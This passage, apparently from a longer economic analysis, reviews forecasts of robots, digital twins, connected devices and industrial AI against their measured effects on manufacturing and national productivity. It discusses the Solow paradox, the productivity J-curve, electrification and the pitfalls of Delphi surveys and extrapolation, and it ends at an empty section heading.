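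The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on what counts as having a digital twin. It may have been roughly right if a twin of one machine counts, and it was probably much too high if companies needed a fully working one. The trade fair's version, in which half of major companies would model their complete value chains, was almost certainly wrong, because most companies in PwC's 2022 survey were still at an early stage of going digital.

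### The German forecasts for 2025

Bauer, Schlund and colleagues (2014) produced the best-known German estimate of how much connected factories would be worth. Their study, *Industrie 4.0*, was carried out by a Fraunhofer research institute for Bitkom, with funding from Deutsche Telekom, the chipmaker Infineon and the software company SAP. They estimated that Industry 4.0 could add €78 billion to the value added of six industries by 2025, or 1.7 percent a year. Machinery makers would gain the most, at €23 billion, followed by carmakers at €15 billion. Information technology, electrical equipment, chemicals and farming accounted for the rest.

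The estimates came from expert interviews because there were only a few working examples to study. Bauer and colleagues expected the benefits to arrive gradually. Bitkom's president wrote in the foreword that the effects of widespread use could be estimated only roughly.

Bitkom (2014) also presented figures for each of the six industries. Their combined value added was €343.5 billion in 2013 and was forecast to reach €422.1 billion in 2025. The forecast attributed the whole increase of €78.6 billion to Industry 4.0 and included no estimate of how much the industries would have grown without it.

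This makes the forecast almost impossible to check against national statistics. If the six industries' value added passed €422 billion in 2025, that would not show that Industry 4.0 had worked, because price increases of 1.7 percent a year would have been enough without any real growth. A recession or a loss of export markets could also keep value added below that figure even if Industry 4.0 had delivered everything the experts expected. A proper test would have to compare similar companies with and without the technology.

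Bitkom's own description of the estimate changed too. In 2014 its president wrote of "at least" €78 billion in additional value added. In a later press release, Bitkom said Industry 4.0 could produce productivity gains of "up to" €78.5 billion. The later wording turned a minimum into a maximum and replaced value added with productivity, although value added can grow simply because companies sell more.

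A year after the Fraunhofer study, Roland Berger's *Die digitale Transformation der Industrie* (2015), produced with the German industry federation BDI, put the potential of digitalisation at €425 billion for Germany by 2025 and €1.25 trillion for European industry. If Europe failed to adapt, it could instead lose €605 billion. The German figure is more than five times the €78 billion forecast by Bauer and colleagues, but the two probably measure different things. Roland Berger seems to have added up the gains over ten years, while the €78 billion is the increase in a single year's value added by 2025. If the six industries had grown steadily to the level that Bauer and colleagues forecast, their extra value added over the twelve years would have totalled about €500 billion, so the two forecasts may have been equally optimistic.

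PwC's prediction that more than 80 percent of companies would have digitised their value chains within five years is easier to check. PwC also said that German industry would invest €40 billion a year in Industry 4.0 until 2020. The first prediction was too high. In 2025 only 71 percent of German manufacturers told Bitkom they used any Industry 4.0 applications, and using one application is much easier than digitising a value chain.

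### McKinsey's estimates for connected devices

In 2015 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that connected devices could generate between $3.9 trillion and $11.1 trillion a year in economic value by 2025. Unusually for a forecaster, it later published a comparison with its earlier numbers. In *The Internet of Things*, Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) used the same method to estimate how much value companies and consumers had captured by 2020, and revised the forecast for 2025. The table shows the figures for all uses, for factories and for homes, with the ratio of the new estimate to the old one at the low and high ends of each range.

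| | 2015 estimate | 2021 estimate | Ratio, low end | Ratio, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses, 2020 | $1.1–3.6 trillion | $0.74–1.6 trillion | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Factories, 2020 | $350–1,075 billion | $140–360 billion | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Homes, 2020 | $60–100 billion | $90–160 billion | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| All uses, 2025 | $3.9–11.1 trillion | $2.8–6.3 trillion | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Factories, 2025 | $1,200–3,700 billion | $690–1,750 billion | 0.58 | 0.47 |
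| Homes, 2025 | $200–350 billion | $280–520 billion | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Chui and colleagues wrote that the $1.6 trillion of value captured in 2020 was towards the lower end of the range expected in 2015. This is a generous reading, because $1.6 trillion is the top of their own range for 2020. The bottom of that range, $740 billion, is below anything McKinsey had expected. Elsewhere in the same document, they put the value generated in 2020 at $1.3 trillion.

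McKinsey's "factories" category, which includes hospitals and farms as well as manufacturing plants, did worse than connected devices in general. McKinsey had expected this category to produce more value than any other, but even the highest estimate for 2020 barely reached the bottom of the range forecast in 2015. Homes did better than McKinsey had forecast using the same method, partly because the share of households in developed countries with devices such as robot vacuum cleaners rose from 3 to 10 percent. People could buy these devices and switch them on without reorganising anything.

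The figures for 2020 are all estimates, not measurements like a count of robots. McKinsey's experts judged what fraction of potential users had adopted each application and how much it helped them, and the model combined these judgements with the size of each market. The estimates include benefits to consumers that do not appear in GDP. McKinsey advises companies on connected devices, which gave it some reason to see a large opportunity, so its decision to cut the estimates is more believable.

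The model helps locate the error because its parts resemble the steps linking plant-level results to national ones. Excluding changes in market size, slower adoption explained 75 percent of the cut to the high forecast for 2025, and smaller benefits per user explained the other 25 percent. McKinsey counted only adoption at scale, not pilots, and found that 70 percent of manufacturers had been unable to get beyond pilots. Chui and colleagues thought the technology was generally good enough, and blamed organisational problems, costs, security and difficulty getting different systems to work together. In manufacturing, the estimated benefit of predictive maintenance (repairing a machine when its data suggest it is about to fail) also fell substantially.

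McKinsey's *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030*, a summary of the 2021 study, conceded that the market had grown "not as fast as we expected in 2015". Yet the revised forecast still required the value factories get from connected devices to grow almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025, or about 37 percent a year. That is about the same growth rate that forecasters in the 1980s wrongly expected for American robots.

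The revision can also be read as a delay. If growth is steady between the new estimates for 2025 and 2030, connected devices will reach the original 2025 range two and a half to four years late. The delay is longer for factories, where McKinsey's high estimate for 2030, $3.3 trillion, is still below the $3.7 trillion high estimate it made in 2015 for 2025.

### Potential savings and achieved ones

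There is much less evidence about what digital twins have achieved in factories than about how many companies say they have one. Predictive maintenance accounts for 40 percent of spending on digital twin software, according to market research cited by Thomas. Yet Thomas found only limited research on what factories gain by switching to it from other kinds of maintenance. Most estimates come from individual firms, use many different measures and vary widely.

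Surveys of managers' opinions are more common. Process Excellence Network's *Manufacturing firms reduce downtime & operational costs with digital twins* reports a 2025 survey in which more than 40 percent of manufacturing firms were piloting digital twins. Almost two-thirds of respondents named reduced downtime and operating costs as benefits. The organisers of an industry conference ran the survey before the event, and it measured what managers believe about digital twins, not how much downtime fell. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 79 percent of respondents agreed that digital twins make predictive maintenance possible and prevent unplanned stoppages, and 58 percent agreed that they make production more efficient. More than half of the companies surveyed did not use digital twins, so many of these answers cannot have come from experience.

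Neither survey followed factories over time, so both could easily credit digital twins with advantages their users already had. A factory that builds a digital twin is probably well run already, because it needs good data and skilled staff first. The American technology surveys of 1988 and 1993 had the same problem.

Thomas gives a plausible reason why results should vary so much. A more accurate and detailed model costs more, and each improvement tends to cost more than the last, while the benefits eventually level off. A digital twin is therefore most likely to pay for itself when the real system is complicated and mistakes are expensive, as in the assembly of a Boeing 787, which has millions of parts. At the other extreme, Thomas imagines a digital twin of a stapler, with sensors tracking each staple and the pressure on it, which would cost far more than the occasional bent staple. Many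 factory machines fall in between, and a few sensors or a simple model may be a better investment. General Motors' success with an expert system for spotting failing car dealers fits this pattern. If Thomas is right, some manufacturers without a digital twin may have decided sensibly.

Thomas also estimated how much digital twins could save American manufacturers if the whole industry adopted them. Thomas started with the possible savings from all future investment in data tracking and analysis, about $88.6 billion a year, and assumed that digital twins would be the most expensive 15 percent of these investments, which would account for $37.9 billion of the savings. Because the 15 percent is an educated guess, Thomas also ran a simulation that varied it and other important assumptions. The median result was $27.2 billion a year, and 90 percent of the results were between $16.1 billion and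 $38.6 billion. The headline estimate of $37.9 billion is therefore near the top of that range, and Thomas concluded that the potential is probably "in the low tens of billions of dollars".

All of these amounts are potential savings. According to the market research that Thomas used, American spending on digital twin software was about $1.4 billion in 2021, including spending by hospitals, energy companies and other buyers outside manufacturing. The software is only part of the cost of a digital twin, but such a small market suggests that manufacturers were far from full adoption.

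Thomas's estimate of the full potential savings, $37.9 billion, is about 1.3 percent of American manufacturing's annual value added of nearly $3 trillion. Gartner expected a 10 percent gain in effectiveness. Exactly what that meant is unclear, but Thomas's estimate makes an average gain of that size look very unlikely. A factory with complicated equipment and frequent, expensive breakdowns could still save much more than the average.

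## From factories to national productivity

Manufacturing now accounts for about a tenth of the American economy, so Thomas's estimate for digital twins, 1.3 percent of manufacturing's value added, is a little over 0.1 percent of the economy. If manufacturing productivity grows 1 percentage point a year faster, national productivity grows about 0.1 points faster. In the 1980s, when manufacturing was closer to a fifth of the economy, the effect would have been about 0.2 points. Factory automation would therefore transform national productivity only if the gains inside factories were very large or spread well beyond them.

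### The official figures since the 1970s

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official American figures for labour productivity in manufacturing and in nonfarm business as a whole. Nonfarm business includes manufacturing and makes up about three-quarters of the economy.

| Period | Manufacturing, % a year | All nonfarm business, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| About 1949–73 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 1973–79 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
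| 1979–90 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 1990–95 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1995–2000 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 2001–07 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 2007–19 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 2019 to mid-2026 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The figures up to 2000 come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publications, *Multifactor Productivity Trends in Manufacturing, 2001* (2004) and *Multifactor Productivity Trends, 2001* (2003). Most of the later figures come from a 2026 article by Jill Janocha Redmond of the BLS and from the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 2.7 percent for nonfarm business in 2001–07 is an average of the yearly changes in the BLS's *Labor productivity growth*.

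Small differences in the table don't mean much. The Bureau has revised its data since 2004, and the current figures, in FRED's *Manufacturing Sector* series, average 4.5 percent a year for 1996–2000 instead of 4.1. The Bureau also measures output differently in the two columns and warns against comparing them directly. Comparing each column with itself over time is safer. On that basis, manufacturing productivity grew faster in each successive period from the 1970s to 2007, and then almost stopped growing.

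The latest data continue the recent pattern. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity rose 1.1 percent in manufacturing and 2.2 percent in nonfarm business. In the third quarter, manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent and nonfarm productivity at 3.6 percent, according to first estimates reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are very erratic, and nonfarm growth over the full year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

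### Why factories did well in the 1980s

American factories became more productive in the 1980s, even though robot sales collapsed and General Motors wasted a great deal of money. Total factor productivity (TFP), which the Bureau then called multifactor productivity, fell by 0.6 percent a year in manufacturing from 1973 to 1979, then rose by 1.1 percent a year from 1979 to 1990. In nonfarm business as a whole, it barely grew in either period.

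Manufacturing's lead was probably larger than these figures suggest. The Bureau counts materials, energy and purchased services among a factory's inputs, but leaves them out when it measures the whole economy. The same saving is a smaller share of total costs than of labour and capital costs alone. If purchases made up half of manufacturers' costs, a gain of 1.1 percent on the manufacturing measure would be about 2.2 percent on the national one.

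Estimates of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1980s depend heavily on the data and the years chosen. Steindel's study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Manufacturing Productivity and High-Tech Investment* (1992), found that output per employee grew by 5 percent a year from 1983 to 1989. The Bureau's 2004 figures show output per hour growing by about 2.8 percent a year over the same period. Output per employee rises faster than output per hour when factories lengthen their hours after a recession, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The final year also matters. Gullickson's *Multifactor productivity in manufacturing industries* (1992) found that TFP grew by 1.6 percent a year from 1979 to 1988, matching its pace before 1973. Extending the period to 1990 reduces the rate to 1.1 percent because TFP fell in both 1989 and 1990.

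Output per hour rose by 33 percent between 1979 and 1990, but robots can account for almost none of the improvement. They had probably eliminated about 74,000 jobs by 1990, or 0.4 percent of a manufacturing workforce of about 18 million. Robots may also have improved quality or let factories run longer, but their total effect would have had to be about 80 times their direct effect on labour to produce the whole rise.

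Robots also could not have been the main cause of the gains, because the largest gains were in other industries. TFP in transportation equipment, which includes cars and had the most robots, grew by only 0.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1990. It grew by 2.1 percent in textiles, 2.5 percent in lumber, and 3.2 percent in industrial machinery, the fastest-growing category, which includes computers. Much of manufacturing's improvement therefore came from making better computers.

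Computers in factories are a better candidate than robots for explaining the acceleration in manufacturing productivity, but the timing fits poorly. Steindel found that computers and other high-tech equipment per manufacturing employee grew by 20.2 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, when productivity was weak, and by only 7.9 percent a year from 1983 to 1989, when it was strong. By 1989 the rest of the economy had about twice as much of this equipment per employee as manufacturing did, yet its productivity was growing much more slowly. Steindel did find that industries with more high-tech equipment tended to be more productive. This relationship could explain a meaningful part of the acceleration within the 1980s, but most of it remained unexplained.

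Some of the improvement may have had little to do with new technology. Output grew more slowly in the 1980s than in the 1970s, and the Bureau attributed the recovery in TFP mainly to slower growth in manufacturers' inputs. Closing an inefficient plant, as General Motors did at Fremont, raises the industry's average even if no other plant improves. Factories also bought 24 percent more outside services in 1990 than in 1979, while their own workers' hours fell by 7 percent. Hiring a cleaning company instead of employing cleaners raises output per hour in manufacturing without saving any labour nationally. But such outsourcing cannot explain the recovery in TFP, because purchased services are counted as an input to TFP.

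### Solow's remark

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters*, a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman that argued that factories are important to the economy. Economists have offered four main explanations for what became known as the Solow paradox. There may have been too few computers to matter yet, statisticians may have missed the gains, or the gains may have been small or slow to arrive.

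The first explanation is that even very rapid growth in computing has a modest effect on productivity while computers are a small part of the economy. Economists usually estimate what a type of equipment contributes to growth by multiplying its share of costs by its growth rate. If computers account for 2 percent of a country's costs and the amount of computing equipment per hour worked grows by 20 percent a year, they add 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth.

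By this method, information technology added 0.1 percentage points a year to nonfarm productivity growth before 1973, 0.3 points from 1973 to 1979 and 0.5 points from 1979 to 1990. Computers thus already accounted for about a third of productivity growth when Solow was writing. Their contribution was hard to see in the total because other sources of growth had weakened so much. TFP growth had fallen from 1.9 to 0.3 percent a year, and other equipment and buildings were also contributing less.

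The main weakness of this method is that it assumes computers were worth what firms paid for them. A company that spends $1 million on a useless system still adds to the estimated contribution of computers. Steindel also explained that counting computing power can exaggerate its benefits, because firms start using computers for less valuable tasks as prices fall. A computer a hundred times as powerful may be much less than a hundred times as useful. But prices may have fallen more slowly than the official index suggested, because that index could leave out the cost of software, installation and training.

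### The acceleration of 1995–2004

Nonfarm productivity growth rose from 1.6 percent a year in 1990–95 to 2.5 percent in 1995–2000, and it stayed high until 2004. Information technology's contribution to that growth rose from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, which accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.9-point acceleration. Faster growth in total factor productivity accounts for most of the rest. This is good evidence that there had been too few computers to have a large effect before, and some evidence that their benefits came late.

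The productivity acceleration of the late 1990s is much weaker evidence for automated factories. From 1995 to 2000, TFP grew by 8.2 percent a year in electronic equipment and 7.7 percent in industrial machinery, the two industries that made most of the computers and chips. It grew by 1.3 percent a year in transportation equipment and did not grow in nondurable manufacturing, which includes food, paper and chemicals. The McKinsey Global Institute's 2001 study of the acceleration traced most of it to six industries, none of which was a major buyer of robots: computers, semiconductors, telecommunications, securities trading, wholesaling and retailing.

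An earlier comparison, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, seemed more favourable to computer users. Manufacturing sectors that used computers heavily increased output per hour by 5.7 percent a year from 1990 to 1996, compared with 2.6 percent in other manufacturing sectors. Before 1973, output per hour had grown slightly more slowly in the heavy users than in the others. But computer makers were themselves heavy users, so part of the 5.7 percent probably came from making computers rather than using them. Across 34 sectors of the economy, the article found no relationship between growth in computer use and growth in TFP. Firms were mostly replacing workers and other equipment with cheaper computers, which raises output per hour but not necessarily TFP.

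This supports the view that the gains from using computers were small, at least until the mid-1990s. But the evidence is not conclusive, because more than three-quarters of computers were in trade, finance and other services, where output is hard to measure. For banks, official statisticians estimated output growth from employment, so measured labour productivity could not rise even when banks installed cash machines.

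### The slowdown after 2004

Mismeasurement explains the level of productivity in services better than it explains changes in the growth rate. For it to explain the whole pattern, statisticians would have had to miss large gains before 1995, capture them for a decade and then start missing them again. Sprague (2021) estimated that the slowdown since 2005 had reduced nonfarm business output by a total of $10.9 trillion, which statisticians would have had to overlook on top of whatever they were already missing. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that errors in measuring information technology had been at least as large during the boom as after it.

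Manufacturing is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. The output of car and steel plants is much easier to measure than that of banks, yet productivity growth slowed the most in manufacturing. Manufacturing output per hour was nearly 4 percent lower in the third quarter of 2025 than at the start of 2011. Between early 2010 and late 2025, factory output rose 9 percent, while hours worked rose nearly 10 percent. American factories had more robots, sensors and software in those years than ever before.

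Computer manufacturing alone doesn't explain the slowdown. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found in *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026) that manufacturing productivity grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2005 and by 0.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2023. Growth was slower in the second period in 25 of the 27 industries with data.

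Weaker investment explains part of the slowdown in the wider economy. Firms' use of capital grew by 4.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2000 but by only 2.3 percent a year from 2007 to 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Computers were widespread by the later period, so a small stock of them could no longer explain weak growth.

No single explanation fits both the boom and the slowdown. Most likely, computers were too few to matter much at first, and their later gains were real but concentrated in a few industries and lasted about a decade. Anyone who argues that the gains from industrial automation are merely late has to explain why manufacturing productivity stopped growing some 30 years after flexible manufacturing systems came into use.

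### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that gains from a major new technology appear late because firms have to reorganise to benefit from it. Firms train workers, rewrite procedures and redesign products, which takes time that workers could have spent making things to sell. Accountants and statisticians rarely count the result of this complementary investment as an asset, so measured productivity falls. Later, the new methods raise output, and productivity appears to jump because most of the investment behind it went unrecorded.

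Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. It adopts a new system and has ten of them spend two years learning and reorganising. Output then rises to $11 million a year if the system works, or returns to $10 million if it fails. The example ignores the price of the equipment.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Output per worker if the system works | Output per worker if it fails |
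|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $110,000 | $100,000 |

In the successful case, measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 22 percent, for a lasting gain of 10 percent over its original level. The factory loses $2 million of output in the first two years and recovers it by the end of the fourth. The successful and failed projects look exactly the same in the first two years, so a fall in productivity after adoption is not evidence that a gain will follow.

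The same effect can appear nationally, but only if the uncounted investment is very large. To hide 1 percentage point of growth every year for a decade, that investment would have to rise from nothing to about 10 percent of national output. American companies spent close to $500 billion on computers in the 1990s, according to Issues in Science and Technology, which is less than 1 percent of output for the decade. To hide that much growth, they would have had to spend more than ten times as much on reorganisation as on computers. Some research on stock prices suggests that investors did value the uncounted investment that accompanied computers that highly, but the result may instead reflect well-run companies owning more computers.

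Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that including unmeasured investment related to computers and software would make American total factor productivity about 16 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. Spread over four decades, that would add a little under 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. The correction is substantial but much smaller than the fall in productivity growth after 1973.

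### Electric motors

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, gives the standard historical example of a delayed gain. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not reach half until around 1920.

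In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts along the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners built multi-storey factories to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to their power needs rather than the order of the work. The first factories to use electricity often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

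The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up cheaper, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order workers used them. A breakdown no longer had to stop every machine on the same shaft. But tearing down a sound factory to get these benefits made little sense, so many owners waited until their buildings and equipment wore out.

Manufacturing TFP grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David calculated that growth in the capacity of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. The other half would be due to causes such as assembly lines and better management, some of which could also have led factories to buy more motors.

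David published this account in 1990, several years before gains from computers showed clearly in the national productivity figures, and the acceleration after 1995 seemed to support it. But electrification is one case, and economists remember it because it succeeded. No history of a technology that was still disappointing people after 20 years is as famous. A fair estimate of how often slow starts lead to large gains would have to include such technologies.

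### AI in American factories

Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson looked for the J-curve in individual businesses in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). They used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. The data cover industrial uses of AI, such as recognising defects in images, and mostly predate chatbots.

Adopting AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run. Factories accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests they were changing how they produced things rather than just testing software. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the losses at older plants came from giving up structured management practices, such as regularly tracking production targets. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

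This last condition matters because, if adoption drives some firms out of business, a study of the survivors will show a recovery even when the average adopter lost money. Selection may also have made early adoption look more beneficial than it was, as it did with plant automation in the Census surveys of 1988 and 1993. The evidence for short-term losses is more convincing than the evidence for later gains because selection would tend to hide losses.

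Summaries of the research can overstate how certain the recovery is. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes the Census evidence as showing disruption followed by improvement for most firms. It also argues that AI-assisted software development is at the bottom of its own J-curve. That may be right, but one could make the same argument about any technology with disappointing results. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a J-curve in profitability among large companies that had integrated AI deeply into their business, but little effect on their productivity.

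### Telling "late" from "never"

A claim that productivity gains are delayed is testable if it includes a date for their arrival and a reason for the delay. If factories need five years to reorganise, plants that adopted a technology ten years ago should be more productive than otherwise similar plants that adopted it two years ago. The test has to follow the same plants over time and include those that closed or gave up the technology. McGuckin and colleagues followed plants for only five years, so their results are consistent with either a long delay or no gain.

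Records of spending on retraining and redesign would also help test the J-curve explanation. If it is right, productivity should fall more at first, and rise more later, in plants that retrain their workers and redesign production. It gives no reason to expect a later gain in plants that bought the equipment and changed nothing else. If retraining and redesign make no difference to later productivity, the J-curve is probably the wrong explanation.

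Gains also have to appear beyond the adopting firms. A factory can raise its output per worker by taking customers from a rival, without making the industry more productive. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes testing for this with linked Canadian business records. It sets out in advance what the data should look like if gains arrive after an initial dip, level off, or come partly at rivals' expense, which makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result as a delay.

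Transportation equipment, which includes cars and aircraft, was the industry with the most robots, so it provides a rough test of whether the automation of the 1980s raised productivity. Its TFP growth rose from 0.2 percent a year in 1979–90 to 0.5 percent in 1990–95 and 1.3 percent in 1995–2000. This pattern is consistent with delayed gains from robots, but lean production was also spreading through American car plants in the 1990s. Growth in 1995–2000 was still below the 1.5 percent a year achieved before 1973, when there were hardly any robots.

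### How much robots added to growth

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels made the best-known international estimate in *Robots at Work* (2018). They compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that labour productivity grew faster where robots per hour worked had risen more. They calculated that robots had added about 0.36 percentage points a year to these countries' labour productivity growth, or roughly 15 percent of that growth. They also found higher total factor productivity and lower prices in the industries that adopted more robots.

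Industries that were already improving might have bought more robots, so Graetz and Michaels also measured how well each industry's work suited robots. They used the share of hours in 1980 spent on tasks that robots later took over, and the amount of reaching and handling in each industry's jobs. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, since work that suits robots probably also suits other kinds of automation. If car plants installed robots, better machine tools and new production software together, the estimated effect of robots could include the effects of all three.

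Graetz and Michaels's estimate seems too high for the United States. Robots had probably replaced about 316,000 workers there by just after 2005, about 0.2 percent of the 140 million people then employed. Spread over 25 years, that saving in labor is about 0.01 percentage points a year. Even five times as many robots per worker, a high density for the period, would give only about 0.05 points. Either robots added far more output than the workers they replaced would have produced, or the estimate includes gains from other improvements in the same industries.

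Gilbert Cette, Aurélien Devillard and Vincenzo Spiezia reached a more cautious conclusion in a 2021 study of 30 rich countries from 1975 to 2019. They estimated how much robots contributed to productivity growth through both growth in equipment per worker and TFP. The contribution was significant in Germany and Japan from 1975 to 1995 and in several eastern European countries after 2005, but they found no sign that robots had revived productivity growth generally. This fits better with the slow growth of the 2010s, when factories installed robots in record numbers.

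### Forecasts of national productivity

Forecasters have missed every major change in the national productivity trend since the 1970s. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, lists such changes among the main causes of its large forecast errors. In the mid-1970s, forecasters generally expected productivity growth to return to its high postwar rate, but it stayed low for two decades.

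By the mid-1990s official forecasters had become used to slow growth. The CBO and the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity to grow by a little over 1 percent a year in the long run. It grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year from 1996 to 2000, an outcome ratio of more than 2. But Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1996 that productivity was probably growing faster than in the official figures, partly because those figures showed an implausible decline in productivity in many services.

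After almost a decade of fast productivity growth, forecasters went from underestimating it to overestimating it. In 2004, Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, who had done some of the most detailed research on computers and growth, projected that private-sector productivity would grow 2.6 percent a year over the next decade. Nonfarm productivity grew an average of 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2014. The outcome ratio was about 0.6, although the two measures cover slightly different parts of the economy.

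Forecasters in both decades gave too much weight to recent productivity growth. The average growth rate since the late 1940s, about 2.2 percent a year as of 1995 and 2.3 percent as of 2004, would have been closer to the outcome both times. It would not have helped in 1973, when the postwar average was 2.9 percent and growth over the next six years averaged 1.2 percent a year.

These errors were between 1 and 2 percentage points a year. Robots in the United States plausibly added 0.01 points a year by replacing workers. The errors were at least a hundred times larger than that, so even a perfect forecast of robot sales would have been almost useless for predicting national productivity.

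## Why the forecasts went wrong

Nearly all the forecasts of robots, expert systems and connected factories were too high, although different people made them over about forty years, using very different methods. Forecasters asked experts, extended sales curves, surveyed buyers, listed the jobs machines could do, visited admired factories and built mathematical models. These methods fail in different ways, but most of the failures raise the forecast.

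### Asking experts

A Delphi survey turns individual guesses into a group average and a range. *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop* (Evans, Albus and Barbera, 1978) describes a Delphi survey of 31 researchers, robot makers and robot users who met in Williamsburg, Virginia, in July 1977. Participants filled in a questionnaire before the meeting, discussed the first results and then answered again. The organisers asked anyone whose second answer was far from the first average to explain why. Asking for these explanations produces useful arguments, but it also makes agreeing with the group easier than disagreeing.

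One participant wrote that all past estimates of how fast robots were coming had been "far too high", and that the new ones probably were too, because the economics of robots were improving too slowly. Another distrusted the "bland consensus" about what robots needed to be able to do, and thought few people really knew because hardly anyone had tried the jobs and worked out whether a robot would be profitable. Averaging the answers could not make up for that lack of experience.

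The panel forecast American robot shipments for three years:

| Year | Robots forecast | Robots sold or ordered | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,300 | about 1,450 | 1.1 |
| 1985 | 3,300 | about 6,200 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 12,200 | about 4,900 | 0.40 |

The panel missed both the carmakers' buying boom of the mid-1980s and the slump that followed. It forecast $700 million for 1990, and orders reported in the Los Angeles Times came to $517 million, or 74% of that. The forecast was closer in dollars than in number of robots only because the robots ordered cost nearly twice as much on average as the panel had assumed.

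Even in units, the 1977 panel came closer than the 1980 to 1982 forecasts of 1990 sales, which had ratios between 0.12 and 0.23. The later forecasts could draw on three to five more years of information, but they date from a time of much greater excitement about robots, which seems to have outweighed the extra information.

The Michigan Delphi panel, one of these later forecasters, had between 36 and 60 participants, and as many as 90 percent of them came from companies that used robots. Hunt and Hunt noted that its results were interim and had not reached the agreement or precision usual for a Delphi survey. People at companies that use robots may know little about why other firms haven't bought any, and the national total depended mostly on those other firms.

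The panel expected light manufacturers to buy more robots than carmakers, but its own answers gave reason to doubt this. It reported that companies wanted a robot to pay for itself within two to three years, and it expected this requirement to stay the same or get stricter in most industries. A typical single-robot installation cost about $125,000, so it would have had to save $42,000 to $63,000 a year. Car plants could meet that requirement more easily than most because they paid some of the highest wages in manufacturing.

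### Extending a growth curve

Extrapolation requires only a few years of sales and a growth rate, but it works badly for a new technology. A few large customers can produce very fast growth, and their purchases are a poor guide to what other customers will buy.

*An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology*, published in 1987, surveyed 253 plants that used these systems. It found rapid exponential growth everywhere except Eastern Europe and concluded that "factory-of-the-future concepts will become widespread soon". But a survey of users can't show why other plants had decided against the technology. Ayres cited a forecast by the Yankee Group, a market-research firm, that the number of flexible manufacturing systems in the United States would grow by more than 40 percent a year, from 46 at the start of 1985 to 280 by 1990. Even then, at a dozen machines each,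 the systems would have contained only about 3,400 machine tools, compared with the 103,000 numerically controlled ones the country already had in 1983.

A technology's growth usually slows when it has to reach a different kind of customer. Numerically controlled machine tools went on sale in the mid-1950s, and by the early 1960s people considered them a serious threat to machinists' jobs. Hunt and Hunt cited a 1978 survey of small firms that did not use these tools but seemed likely to benefit from them. More than 72 percent had never evaluated the tools. Small firms often found them too expensive, and few people knew how to program them. The tools also had no advantage over ordinary machines unless a job needed great precision or moderately large batches.

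Forecasters can make the same mistake in a slump. During the 1961 recession, the economist Walter Buckingham wrote that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never go back to making cars, partly because automation had taken their jobs. But the car industry set new employment records in the mid-1960s.

### Asking buyers about their plans

Plans are better evidence when they come from a large buyer with a budget. Hunt and Hunt added up the carmakers' announced plans, which came to nearly 20,000 robots by 1990, and allowed for an error of about 25 percent either way. Other manufacturers had published much less, so Hunt and Hunt had to guess that those companies would have between 35,000 and 75,000 robots. The shortfall was probably greatest outside the car industry, where Hunt and Hunt had fewer plans to draw on.

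Even detailed plans are weak evidence of what will happen years later. When General Motors planned to install 14,000 robots, 64 percent of them after 1985, nobody yet knew how well the first ones would work. Managers can also say in a survey that their company plans to adopt a technology without committing any money, whereas placing an order does commit money.

Survey organisers can at least separate planned use from actual use. The U.S. Census Bureau did this in its 1988 and 1993 technology surveys, publishing separate counts of plants that used each technology, planned to use it, or did not use it.

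### Counting the jobs machines could do

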